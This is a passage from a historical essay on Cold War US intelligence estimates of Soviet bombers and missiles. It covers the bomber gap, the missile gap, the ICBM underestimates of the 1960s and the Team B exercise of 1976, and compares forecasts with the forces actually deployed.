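| NIE, March 1956 | 700 by mid-1959 |
| NIE, later in 1956 | about 800 by mid-1960 |
| NIE, 1957 | 400 to 600 in 1960 |
| NIE, 1958 | 100 to 200 in 1960 |

The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all, according to the CIA history, though some counts go up to about 125. It kept about 100 Bears in service as bombers. The agencies made their 1954 forecast before anyone had seen ten Bisons together, and it was more accurate than any of the next four.

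### The Air Force and its friends in Congress

The Soviet display gave American advocates of air power a much better argument for more bombers, which they had wanted since long before the Bison flew. In 1948, a presidential commission called for 120 more bombers than Harry Truman thought advisable, according to Arms Control Wonk.

Their main platform was a Senate subcommittee under Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had been the first secretary of the Air Force. It opened hearings on 16 April 1956, in an election year, to find out whether the Air Force had enough money to do its job. It heard 100 witnesses in 63 sessions, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings*. The most important witness was General Curtis LeMay, whose Strategic Air Command flew the American nuclear bombers. LeMay told the senators that within a few years the Soviet Union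 would have twice as many Bisons as the United States had B-52s, and would gain supremacy in the air.

In June LeMay asked for another $3.8 billion, as the New Zealand newspaper The Press (1956) reported, and told journalists that the proposal was based on war exercises his own command had recently run. The administration had already responded to the alarm. Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown* reports that Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, had raised the B-52 production goal from 17 a month to 20 shortly before the hearings stirred up the Senate. Boeing was then delivering about six a month.

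Senate Democrats wanted to give the Air Force $1.16 billion more than President Eisenhower had requested. Republicans offered $500 million, most of it for B-52s, so the parties disagreed only about the size of the increase. Congress eventually added about $900 million, in a year when the whole defence budget was about $35 billion.

Wilson called the Democrats' proposal "phony". In The Press' *U.S. Air Force Budget* (1956), he disputed the popular impression that the Bison was the equal of the B-52. He said that the B-52 flew higher and farther, and that the Soviet Union had no tankers, without which the Bison could reach only a limited number of American targets except on one-way missions. Wilson was defending the president's budget, but his point about tankers was sound. The agencies had written in March that the Soviet Union probably could not yet refuel bombers in flight.

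The subcommittee split along party lines, and its two Republicans rejected the majority report. In *Dissenting View of Symington Airpower Report*, Saltonstall (1957) complained that the report dealt almost exclusively with the years since 1953, when Eisenhower took office. Saltonstall argued that American air, naval and ground forces together were superior to the Soviet Union's, and that the United States could never engage in "a numbers race with Russia". The bomber gap was evidently useful to Democrats as well as to the Air Force.

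### Photographs and factory counts

Evidence that disproved the estimates began to arrive while the Senate was still considering the budget. The U-2, a new CIA spy plane that flew at about 70,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet fighters, first crossed the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. Its route passed over several military airfields so that the CIA could look for Bisons. The next day another U-2 photographed the Moscow factory that made them. The July flights covered nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them, though the Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100. Based on these photographs, the White House turned down Air Force requests for more B-52s.

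The agencies believed that Soviet long-range bombers had about 25 home bases, so the U-2 had photographed roughly a third of them. An empty runway in 1956 was also weak evidence of how many bombers the factories would build by 1960. To forecast that, analysts estimated how many bombers were leaving the factories and how many were reaching operational units.

The second estimate of 1956 projected about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in service by the middle of 1957. In May 1957, the CIA board that drafted the estimates thought there were only 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears. Those ranges are centered on the January 1956 figures of 40 and 35, so if both sets of numbers were right, the force had not grown in sixteen months.

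The board agreed that this called the forecast of 800 into question, but it put off a revision. It saw inconclusive signs that Bison production was finally increasing, thought several more months of evidence might show where the whole bomber force was heading, and doubted that it should correct one number separately from the other military forecasts. It also described the bomber estimate as "critical and contentious". These are respectable reasons, but they left in force an estimate that its own drafters doubted. The next estimate, at the end of 1957, still forecast 400 to 600 Soviet heavy bombers by 1960. The agencies did not lower the figure to 100 to 200 until 1958, about two years after the first photographs.

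Wilson moved sooner, cutting the B-52 production goal from 20 a month to 15 in 1957. He said that intelligence had overestimated Soviet production, though Time reported that he also wanted to wait for an improved model. The new goal was still more than twice Boeing's delivery rate when the alarm began.

The public heard almost nothing of the evidence. On 10 July 1956 the Soviet government protested about the first two flights and described much of their routes. Eisenhower stopped the flights and ordered officials not to mention the programme to anyone outside the executive branch. Soviet radar had already tracked the planes, though incompletely, so the secrecy hid the flights more from Americans than from the Soviet government. Eisenhower said privately that Soviet protests were one thing, but that "any loss of confidence by our own people would be quite another".

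So when the CIA began giving out lower figures for Bison production in November 1956, it could not reveal their source. Some members of Congress suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get money, and others that the White House had ordered the new ones to save money. Both suspicions were reasonable, but the officials who could have addressed them were forbidden to. The same secrecy slowed the correction inside the CIA, where security officers cleared so few people to see the photographs that many analysts who could have used them had no access.

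### Deception, assumption and interest

Soviet deception contributed less to the overestimate than is commonly believed. At most, it helped make ten Bisons look like 40. The Air Force had already forecast 247 before the July display, and the agencies based their figures of 700 and 800 on assumptions about Soviet needs. The analysts were honest about those assumptions in that they wrote them down and said what could overturn them. The joint estimate for early 1956 passes the evidence test when read in full, but its conclusions alone come close to failing.

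Every armed service accepted the March 1956 estimate, including the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money. This suggests that the estimate came from shared evidence and assumptions more than from Air Force invention. This agreement isn't conclusive, because the other services may have deferred to the Air Force on aircraft, and the Army could use a bomber threat to justify its anti-aircraft missiles. The second 1956 estimate also erred in both directions. The CIA's *Validity Study and Post Mortem on NIE 11-4-57* (1958) acknowledges that the estimate projected too many heavy bombers and submarines but too few medium bombers, and that it expected the first Soviet intercontinental missile too late. Analysts who always chose the worst case would not have made the last two errors.

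LeMay's public case is harder to defend. According to newspaper reports, he compared a forecast number of Bisons with a number of B-52s as if the planes were equivalent, and left out both the analysts' doubts and the missing tankers. This conveyed more danger than the evidence supported, though as a commander of bombers he may well have believed what he said.

By the end of 1957 the services no longer agreed. John Eisenhower recorded their disagreement over that year's estimate of 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers. The Air Force insisted that the range covered bombers alone, which would make the total with tankers higher. The Army and the Joint Staff thought the estimate was too high, and the Navy preferred the bottom of the range. This is much closer to what the theory of agency incentives predicts, since the service that flew bombers now gave the highest estimate.

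The Air Force continued to defend its higher estimate into 1958. When the CIA's analysts concluded that the Bison programme was winding down, the Air Force suggested that the bombers might be coming from factories at Kuybyshev, Kazan and Irkutsk, which no U-2 had yet photographed. This was possible, but until someone photographed the factories, the lack of evidence could not count against it. In December 1959 a British pilot flew a U-2 over the Kuybyshev factory, and the photographs showed no sign of the bombers.

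## The missile gap, 1957–1961

People stopped paying attention to forecasts of a huge Soviet bomber force when a more frightening weapon appeared. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent and that no defence of the time could stop. In October a version of the same rocket put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. For the next four years many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have several times as many ICBMs as the United States, a supposed lead known as the missile gap. US agencies had at various points expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles by mid-1961, when it actually had four launchers.

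The alarm came after US intelligence had failed to foresee almost every important Soviet missile success of the period, including the first ICBM tests and Sputnik (David 2020). A U-2 had photographed the launch site at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, three weeks before the TASS announcement, but the agencies still did not expect a usable Soviet ICBM until 1960 or 1961. The CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), a briefing from that December, moved the date up to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, which proved too early.

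### Five hundred missiles

The briefing summarised a special estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957). The agencies judged that the Soviet Union would probably have up to ten prototype missiles ready for use sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It could have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. The analysts based this on four launches, two of which had carried satellites. The intelligence chief of the Joint Staff thought that the other two had been rehearsals for the satellite launches, and that the Soviet Union had not yet begun to flight-test a specific ICBM.

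The figure of 500 missiles came from the analysts' own definitions, not from a discovered Soviet plan. They defined ten missiles as a "first operational capability" and 500 as a "substantial" one, wrote that both definitions were arbitrary, and asked how soon Soviet industry could reach them. They repeated the exercise in an August 1958 estimate, which the State Department has published as *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*. This time they expected the first ten missiles in 1959 and thought 500 possible in 1961 or 1962. They warned in a footnote that these numbers "do not represent an estimate of probable Soviet requirements or stockpiles", and admitted that they had no direct evidence of Soviet preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs.

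A careful reader could therefore see that 500 was an estimate of how many missiles Soviet factories could produce. But the 1957 conclusions began with the belief that the Soviet Union would seek a "substantial" capability as rapidly as possible, and "substantial" meant 500. Together, the two statements implied a forecast that the Soviet Union would build 500 missiles as fast as its factories allowed.

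Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the forecast of 500 Soviet ICBMs to the bomber gap. Air Force analysts had calculated that the Soviet Union would need about 500 bombers to hit the American targets it was supposedly planning to attack. In Kaplan's account, when the bombers did not appear, the analysts changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the 500. The swap may not have been that crude, but both forecasts rested on the same belief about Soviet aims, and Sputnik allowed the analysts to keep it.

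### Nine months without a test

From 29 May 1958 to 17 February 1959 the Soviet Union launched no ICBMs from Tyuratam. According to the CIA's history of the U-2 (1992), the agency's analysts correctly inferred that the missile was in trouble. The Air Force assumed that the tests had stopped because the missile was ready to deploy.

The pause in testing could have meant either that the missile was finished or that it didn't work. The number of earlier flights was more informative. By the summer of 1958 the United States had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Convair, which made the American Atlas ICBM, had found that a missile needed at least twenty test flights before anyone could call it reliable.

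The Convair figure came from Thomas Lanphier, assistant to the company's president, who believed in the gap. He had once been an aide to Stuart Symington, who had led the Senate's bomber hearings. Air Force contacts had told Lanphier that CIA staff were hiding many Soviet missile tests from their director, Allen Dulles. In August 1958 Lanphier and Symington took the story to Dulles, who had a committee led by an Air Force colonel investigate. The committee found no extra ICBM tests and suspected that Lanphier's sources had counted shorter-range missiles.

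Lanphier was not persuaded. He reasoned that if the Soviet Union was going to have 100 ICBMs by 1959 or 1960, it must have tested more than six. He was using the forecast to correct the evidence. Over the next few months, Dulles and his staff hesitantly came to the better conclusion that the forecast was wrong. Lanphier's employer stood to win a large contract if the Soviet programme was big, but his reasoning would have been just as circular without that incentive.

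Soviet leaders did their best to hide the trouble. In December 1958 a Soviet delegate at a conference in Geneva said that ICBMs were in mass production, and in November 1959 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that one factory had turned out 250 rockets in a year. In June 1959 two CIA analysts wrote a paper that accepted mass production as a fact. They had some excuse, since earlier Soviet announcements about missiles had usually proved true. President Eisenhower was more sceptical, and reminded reporters that the Soviet government also claimed to have invented the aeroplane, the car and the telephone.

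### The Gaither report and the public alarm

In 1957 Eisenhower asked a panel of outside experts under Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired the board of the RAND Corporation, to study how to protect civilians from nuclear attack. The panel went well beyond that. Its secret report, which reached Eisenhower in November, warned that Soviet ICBMs might be able to destroy the American bomber force on the ground by 1959. It recommended building 600 ICBMs instead of the planned 80 and starting a national programme of fallout shelters. Eisenhower declined to publish the report, but The Washington Post printed the gist of it before the end of the year.

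The panel worried that the Soviet Union could destroy American bombers on the ground even if it had fewer missiles than the United States. The bombers were crowded onto a few dozen bases, so a hundred accurate missiles might have been enough. Analysts at RAND, which did much of its research for the Air Force, made the same argument and preferred the term "deterrence gap". Their argument still depended on how many missiles the Soviets had, and their source for that was unreliable. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its joint estimates to contractors, so RAND saw only the Air Force's figures. Its analysts tested their conclusions against a Soviet attack with 150 or 250 missiles, which they considered cautious. Kaplan notes that they could not have known that some agencies were by then predicting only 50.

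The Air Force welcomed advice that justified a larger and newer fleet, and its leaders adopted the proposals to spread bombers over more bases and keep some in the air. But they resisted putting bombers in underground shelters. Officers objected that shelters might cost $10 billion or more and still fail to protect the aircraft from radiation, but Kaplan thinks they mainly feared losing money for other programmes.

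Public estimates were higher. The columnist Joseph Alsop told newspaper readers in 1958 to expect 1,500 Soviet ICBMs against 130 American ones by 1962. The secret joint estimates allowed for a third as many Soviet missiles, and even the most pessimistic officers at Strategic Air Command guessed about 1,000. Alsop's figure fails the evidence test by a wide margin. In August 1958 Senator John F. Kennedy told the Senate that the years of greatest danger would be 1960 to 1964, and two years later he campaigned for president partly on the claim that the United States had lost its lead in missiles.

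Kennedy and his colleagues were repeating what they had heard, mostly from the Air Force. They did not know that the agencies disagreed or that the U-2 existed. The administration's own testimony also supported their claims. In February 1959 Neil McElroy, the defence secretary, told senators that the Soviet Union might have three times as many ICBMs as the United States in the early 1960s. Newspapers led with that ratio, although he had also explained that any gap would be temporary because the United States was waiting for better, solid-fuel missiles instead of building more of the old kind.

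### What Eisenhower could not reveal

Eisenhower had good reason to doubt the gap. In 1958 he had asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap, and Goodpaster reported that the old estimates had relied on several false assumptions about production. That August, Symington came to the White House and said that the CIA was misleading the president. Eisenhower replied that Symington's sources could not know everything, but he did not mention the U-2 or the radar in Turkey that tracked Soviet tests.

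McElroy and two senior colleagues asked for more U-2 flights in February 1959. McElroy argued that critics would never believe Dulles's reassurances without photographs. Eisenhower refused, partly because a crisis was building over Berlin and he feared the propaganda if the Soviet Union brought down a plane. The next U-2 flight over the Soviet Union took place in July 1959, more than sixteen months after the previous one.

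The harm done by this secrecy became obvious in January 1960. Thomas Gates, the new defence secretary, told Congress that there was no missile gap. He explained that the agencies used to estimate what the Soviet Union could build, and now estimated what it intended to build. Senator Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the Senate hearings, saw this as changing the measure to get a better answer. Dulles, Gates and the Air Force general Nathan Twining each gave a different number of Soviet missiles. Dulles could not say that his number came from overflights, and faced hours of hostile questions.

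But Eisenhower could not have won the argument simply by releasing the secret intelligence, which would have made the gap look smaller but not eliminated it. The U-2 had photographed too little of the Soviet Union to prove that it had no missiles, and the agencies' own estimates still showed a Soviet lead. In February 1960 the agencies expected the Soviets to have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961, while the American schedule of late 1957 called for only 65 Atlas missiles in 1961.

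### One body of evidence, three forecasts

By late 1959 the agencies had abandoned the idea of a Soviet crash programme. A panel of engineers and officers had expected the Soviet Union to conduct 30 to 40 ICBM tests by that summer. It had conducted 25, and the panel called the pace "deliberate". Analysts also began to count missiles on launchers, because a missile without a launcher would be useless in a first attack.

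The intelligence agencies' February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, was the first to forecast the size of the force in this way. The low end of its range assumed one missile factory and the high end two. The services' forecasts for mid-1961 were fairly close, with the Army and Navy expecting about 140 missiles and the Air Force 185. They differed much more about later years because they disagreed about Soviet aims. Most agencies thought the Soviet Union wanted enough missiles to deter an attack, or to strike first if it saw one coming. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought it wanted "decisive military superiority" and predicted 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964.

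Dulles then ordered a search for the missiles themselves. The Air Force had a long list of suspected launch sites, which it handed over only after some pressure. A working group examined about 95 locations. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and rated four others "possible" and none "probable". Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of such a workforce.

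When searches found no missiles, the Air Force concluded only that the searches had missed them. *The Final Overflights of the Soviet Union, 1959-1960*, a chapter of the U-2 history, records that in February 1960 the Air Force still insisted that as many as 100 were in place, while the Army, Navy and CIA doubted that there were any. That month a British pilot flew a U-2 along long stretches of Soviet railway, the only practical way to move such a large missile, and found no launch sites. According to Kaplan, Strategic Air Command officers gave briefings on missiles supposedly hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. On 1 May a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 on its way to photograph suspected sites in the north, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended.

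The next estimate, in August 1960, contained 36 dissenting footnotes. The intelligence agencies conceded in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that they could not identify any operational launch site beyond the test range. They tried to calculate how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to cripple the American bomber force, but the answer varied too much with their assumptions to be useful. They then drew up three possible Soviet missile programmes, and each agency chose one. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the CIA's figure for mid-1961.

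The table compares these forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had, as the CIA later worked out. The figures from 1957 and 1958 are for missiles the agencies thought Soviet industry could supply, while the official figures from 1960 on are for missiles on launchers.

| Forecast of Soviet ICBMs | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| All agencies, December 1957 | 100 to 500 | 500 (by mid-1962) |
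| All agencies, August 1958 | 100 to 500 | 500 (by 1962) |
| Joseph Alsop, 1958 | – | 1,500 (in 1962) |
| Majority, February 1960 | 140 to 200 | 350 to 450 |
| Air Force, February 1960 | 185 | 640 |
| CIA, August 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force, August 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| Army and Navy, August 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Majority, June 1961 | 50 to 100 | 150 to 300 |
| Air Force, June 1961 | at least 120 | 550 |
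| Army and Navy, June 1961 | "a few" | 100 to 200 |
| Majority, September 1961 | 10 to 25 | 75 to 125 |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| **Actual launchers** | **4** | **91** |

### The Corona satellites

To disprove the gap, the agencies had to look almost everywhere that missiles might be in an enormous country. Corona, a secret American satellite that dropped its film back to earth, made this possible. After many failures, its first successful mission in August 1960 photographed more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, though less sharply. A second mission in December covered a suspected launch site at Plesetsk, in the north.

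In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, called the missile gap a hoax. He said that Khrushchev's great ICBM force hardly existed, though he expected the Soviet Union to have many missiles eventually. The June estimate cut the joint forecast for mid-1961 to between 50 and 100, but the analysts could not tell whether they had found few sites because few existed or because they had not looked in the right places.

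Photographs from June and July answered much of that question. They showed two ICBM complexes that closely resembled installations at the test range. Analysts now knew what a launch site looked like from above, so they could rule out many of the places on the old lists of suspected sites. On 6 September the CIA's acting director warned President Kennedy in a memorandum that the June figure was "probably too high" (included in Cabell, *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6*).

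Two weeks later, the agencies estimated Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The first Soviet ICBM flew well but was enormous, and its fuel could not stay in the tanks for long. The analysts concluded that in about 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller model. So the Soviet government was deciding against full production at roughly the time when the Air Force took the pause in testing as a sign that it was moving to full production.

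On the new evidence, the agencies lowered their ICBM estimate but confirmed their earlier estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe. The Air Force dissented from the new ICBM figures, as it had from the old ones. Its forecast of about 250 ICBM launchers by mid-1963 was nearly three times the true figure, which fell within the majority's range of 75 to 125.

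### Were the estimates reasonable?

The CIA's short retrospective, *What was the Missile Gap?*, judges the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". Several facts support this judgment. The Soviet Union had flown an ICBM before the United States, and tested it often and successfully in 1959. Countries usually build a weapon once they have perfected it. The analysts also stated repeatedly that they had little direct evidence. In 1957 and 1958, even the Air Force's rivals, the Army and Navy, accepted the figure of 500.

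The verdict is harder to defend for the estimate of August 1960. The agencies had just spent months looking for launch sites and had found none outside the test range, so forecasts that depended on evidence should have fallen. The Army and Navy cut their forecasts for mid-1961 from 140 to 50, but the CIA's hardly moved from the February range and the Air Force's rose. The Army identified the mistake at the time, writing in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

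The dissents also matched the services' budget interests. The Air Force, which would own most of the American missiles, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which would lose funding to those missiles, gave the lowest. Two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, note in their history of the dispute that the 36 footnotes served the services' short-term interests. Bird and Bird repeat the phrase "reasonable, although erroneous" in their introduction, but a few pages later they list biased analysis among the causes of the gap and say that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit.

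Self-interest can explain low figures as well as high ones, so the Army and Navy may have been nearly right for poor reasons. Their colleagues thought the reasons were poor. According to Kaplan, the head of naval intelligence was already notorious for refusing for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb. But the Army's argument about negative evidence was sound whatever its motive, and anyone at the CIA could have checked it.

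Budgets cannot explain the whole error. A low number suited the Army and Navy, yet they forecast 50 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, when the Soviet Union had four. The CIA had no missile program to fund, and it forecast 150. Every forecast was too high because everyone had wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union would deploy its first ICBM widely. Service interest better explains why the forecasts ranged from 50 to 200, and why the Air Force refused to lower its own as the evidence improved.

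### After the discovery

The Kennedy administration let the news out awkwardly. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, told reporters at a briefing meant to be off the record that he saw no missile gap. The story made the front pages, and the White House denied that anyone had reached a conclusion. On 25 September, four days after the new estimate, somebody leaked it to Alsop, who told his readers that the estimated maximum number of Soviet ICBMs had dropped from about 200 to "well under 50", too few for a surprise attack. McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, made the official announcement in a speech in October, saying that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first. The speech, given at the height of the Berlin crisis, was also meant to show Khrushchev that his bluff had failed.

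By then the United States had been ahead in missiles for some time, probably since 1959 in Bird and Bird's judgment. In March 1961 Kennedy had asked Congress for ten more submarines to carry the Navy's Polaris missiles, which would bring the total to 29, and for enough factory capacity to double the output of Minuteman, the Air Force's new solid-fuelled ICBM. He did not reverse either decision after the September estimate. The United States eventually deployed 41 Polaris submarines and 1,000 Minutemen.

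The United States could have built many more missiles. Gresham reports in Warfare History Network that General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, was pressing for about 10,000 Minutemen. Better intelligence probably made it easier for McNamara to refuse, and Bird and Bird credit the new estimate with allowing a more rational defence programme in 1962 and 1963. There was also a reasonable case for continuing to build. The same analysts who had found so few launchers thought the Soviet Union could add 100 or even 150 a year from about 1963, and the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* acknowledges that later estimates in the 1960s did not allow for how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to catch up.

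Kennedy remained curious about the missile gap, which had helped his campaign. In the spring of 1963 he asked McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, for a study of how it had come about.

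## Team B and the Soviet build-up, 1965–1983

Within months of Kennedy's question, the intelligence agencies had begun to underestimate Soviet forces instead of overestimating them. In October 1964 they wrote that they did not expect the Soviet Union to try to match the total number of American long-range missiles and bombers, and no agency dissented. The Soviet Union then had 209 ICBM launchers. By mid-1970 it had 1,371, well over the 1,054 the United States kept in silos.

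Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat who once worked on estimates at the CIA, compares the agencies' forecasts with what the Soviet Union deployed in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. The last two actual figures below are the level at which a 1972 US-Soviet agreement froze the Soviet force.

| Date of estimate | ICBM launchers expected | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|
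| October 1963 | 400 to 700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500 to 800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500 to 1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The agencies forecast Soviet missile numbers well a year or two ahead, because satellites could photograph silos under construction. For longer forecasts, analysts had to guess what Soviet leaders wanted. They thought a few hundred protected missiles would be enough to deter an American attack, and that Soviet leaders would think so too. Garthoff finds their reasoning hard to understand, since the United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack and had built more than 1,000 missiles.

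Self-interest does not explain this error. The Air Force had the most to gain from a large Soviet force, yet its dissenting 1964 forecast of 600 to 900 launchers by 1970 was also far too low. The agencies did not underestimate everything. In the late 1960s they thought the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 anti-missile launchers. A treaty and its protocol later limited each side to 100.

The 1964 judgment was a reasonable guess about a force that had stopped growing. It is harder to excuse the agencies for repeating it for four years while the silos multiplied, forecasting a modest force even after finding a great many launch sites. In 1960 they had made the opposite mistake when they kept forecasting hundreds of missiles after finding almost no sites.

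### An experiment in competitive analysis

The misses of the 1960s led some people to suspect that the agencies were still too relaxed about the Soviet build-up. This suspicion was strongest on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders. In August 1975 its chairman, the retired admiral George Anderson, proposed to President Ford that separate teams analyze the same evidence so that their judgments could be compared, an exercise known as competitive analysis. William Colby, the director of the CIA, persuaded the board to examine the next estimate first. The board found weaknesses in it and repeated the proposal in April 1976. George Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed.

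This history comes from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), which treats the board's request as legitimate. Garthoff adds that several board members were hostile to détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union, and that some were helping to organise the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against the policy.

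The experiment had three outside teams. Two studied technical questions, one the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the other Soviet air defences. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. The other members were William Van Cleave, a professor, Thomas Wolfe of RAND, and two retired generals, Daniel Graham of the Army and John Vogt of the Air Force. They had five advisers: the ambassadors Foy Kohler and Seymour Weiss, the former Pentagon official Paul Nitze, the serving Air Force general Jasper Welch, and Paul Wolfowitz, then at the government's arms control agency. The CIA's memorandum *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) shows that in mid-August Pipes was still hoping to recruit Nitze.

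In the introduction to its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), Team B says that the organisers deliberately picked members "known to take a more somber view of the Soviet strategic threat". Their task was to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates allowed, and if so, to explain where the estimates had gone wrong. No team was assigned to look for a good case that Soviet aims were more modest. Team B had at most twelve weeks, and it admitted that the report suffered from the haste.

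### Soviet aims

Team B mainly criticized intelligence analysts for what it called mirror-imaging, assuming that Soviet leaders thought as American leaders would in their place. It argued that because Americans regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, the analysts supposed that Soviet leaders did too, and read the whole build-up as an attempt to deter attack. Team B blamed this error on the analysts' reliance on photographs and intercepted signals, which show what weapons a country has but not what it wants them for, and on their neglect of Soviet military writings, history and political doctrine.

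Team B drew much darker conclusions from those sources. It held that Soviet leaders wanted world domination, thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and were building the forces to do it. In its view, they had been cautious only because they were weaker. Team B warned that within ten years they might expect enough superiority to challenge the West directly, and that the danger could reach a first peak between 1980 and 1983.

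The agencies did engage in mirror-imaging, assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. This explains much of the error over ICBMs, and Garthoff finds another case that Team B's sympathisers overlooked. In early 1960 the agencies thought the Soviet Union wanted about 250 medium-range missile launchers, but it went on to deploy 709. American analysts thought of Europe as a secondary theatre, while Soviet planners worried about the American and allied forces just across their borders. But recognising this mistake does not establish what Soviet leaders actually thought. Team B relied on doctrine to infer their intentions, and claimed in its summary that "all the evidence" pointed to an unwavering commitment to global hegemony, though evidence about anyone's intentions is rarely so consistent.

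Ten years later Mikhail Gorbachev was leading a weakening Soviet Union and pressing for disarmament. Soviet officials were also afraid during the years that Team B had picked out as dangerous. In 1981 Soviet intelligence went on alert for a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and its allies, and its alarm peaked in late 1983. The Soviet Union never caught up with the United States in long-range nuclear warheads and bombs. In 1980 it had about 6,000, and the United States had 9,200.

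None of this proves what Soviet leaders believed in 1976. Garthoff concedes that the question cannot be fully settled, though he knows of no evidence that they ever thought they could win a nuclear war. Team B's supporters can point to the 1979 invasion of Afghanistan as the kind of boldness Team B predicted. The CIA drew a narrower conclusion from the invasion, that Soviet leaders might feel freer to act where American interests were less central.

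Civil defence allows a more definite comparison. Team B reported that the Soviet Union aimed to keep casualties in a nuclear war below 10 million, and saw no reason why its current efforts would fail. In March 1980 the CIA calculated that immediate deaths would be about 85 million if the Soviet Union had little or no time to prepare, 60 million if everyone in the cities reached a shelter, and 15 million if the government had also evacuated the cities. Even in the last case, it expected 40 million casualties, including the injured.

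### The Backfire bomber

The Backfire was a new Soviet medium bomber, and the agencies disagreed about whether it could attack the United States. The CIA thought it was meant for targets in Europe, in Asia and at sea. Team B replied that its unrefuelled range hardly mattered, because every Backfire observed so far had a probe for refuelling in flight. The United States planned to refuel its own FB-111 bombers on the way to Soviet targets, and they had a shorter range than the Backfire by any estimate.

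That was a fair point about what the aircraft could do. Team B also acknowledged the evidence against its view: the Soviet Union had no sizeable tanker fleet, its crews had practised little refuelling, and they did not use the Arctic bases that a raid on America would need. But it forecast perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, and argued that these, together with a new short-range bomber called the Fencer, would be more than the nearby targets required. The Soviet Union had 235 Backfires by 1984, so the surplus never appeared, and it trained and based them for the missions the CIA had expected. Twenty years after the bomber gap, the Air Force and Team B had again credited the Soviet Union with an intercontinental threat that depended on tankers it did not have.

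### Submarines that no one could find

American missile submarines were the hardest part of the nuclear force to attack because the Soviet navy could not find them in the open ocean. The intelligence agencies wrote in 1975 that the Soviets had little potential to do so in the next ten years. Team B thought this judgment was far too confident. The Soviet Union was spending heavily on detection methods that did not rely on sound, such as tracking a submarine's magnetic disturbance or wake, and American scientists understood some of these techniques poorly.

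So far this was a reasonable case for more research. Team B then considered why nobody had seen a working system. It found the absence of one "difficult to understand" given how much the Soviet Union had spent, and said this could mean that the Soviets had already deployed some of these systems unseen.

This gets the evidence backwards. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a secret system exists, and a 60 percent chance that the agencies would have noticed it if it did. When they notice nothing, the chance that it exists falls to about 15 percent:

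(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 0.15

If the Soviet Union could hide such a system perfectly, finding nothing would leave the chance that it existed at 30 percent, and could never raise it. Heavy spending on research was some evidence that a system might exist, but the failure to find one was not. Air Force officers had reasoned in much the same way as Team B when they said that missiles missing from photographs were hidden in barns.

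Elsewhere in the same paper, Team B was more careful about the threat, which never materialised. It wanted neutral scientists to review all the evidence, and said nobody could forecast Soviet success or failure with any assurance until they had. It insisted only that the chance of success was not zero, but "little potential" had not meant zero either.

### Missile accuracy and the window of vulnerability

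The most influential alarm of the period concerned the 1,000 Minuteman missiles that made up most of the American ICBM force. They sat in underground silos that an attacker could destroy only with warheads that landed very close. By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had begun to put several warheads on each missile. If those warheads became accurate enough, the Soviet Union might destroy nearly all the silos with some of its missiles and keep the rest aimed at American cities. A president left with bombers and submarines might then hesitate to strike back, and Soviet leaders who expected this might take more risks. People called the years in which such a strike would be possible the "window of vulnerability".

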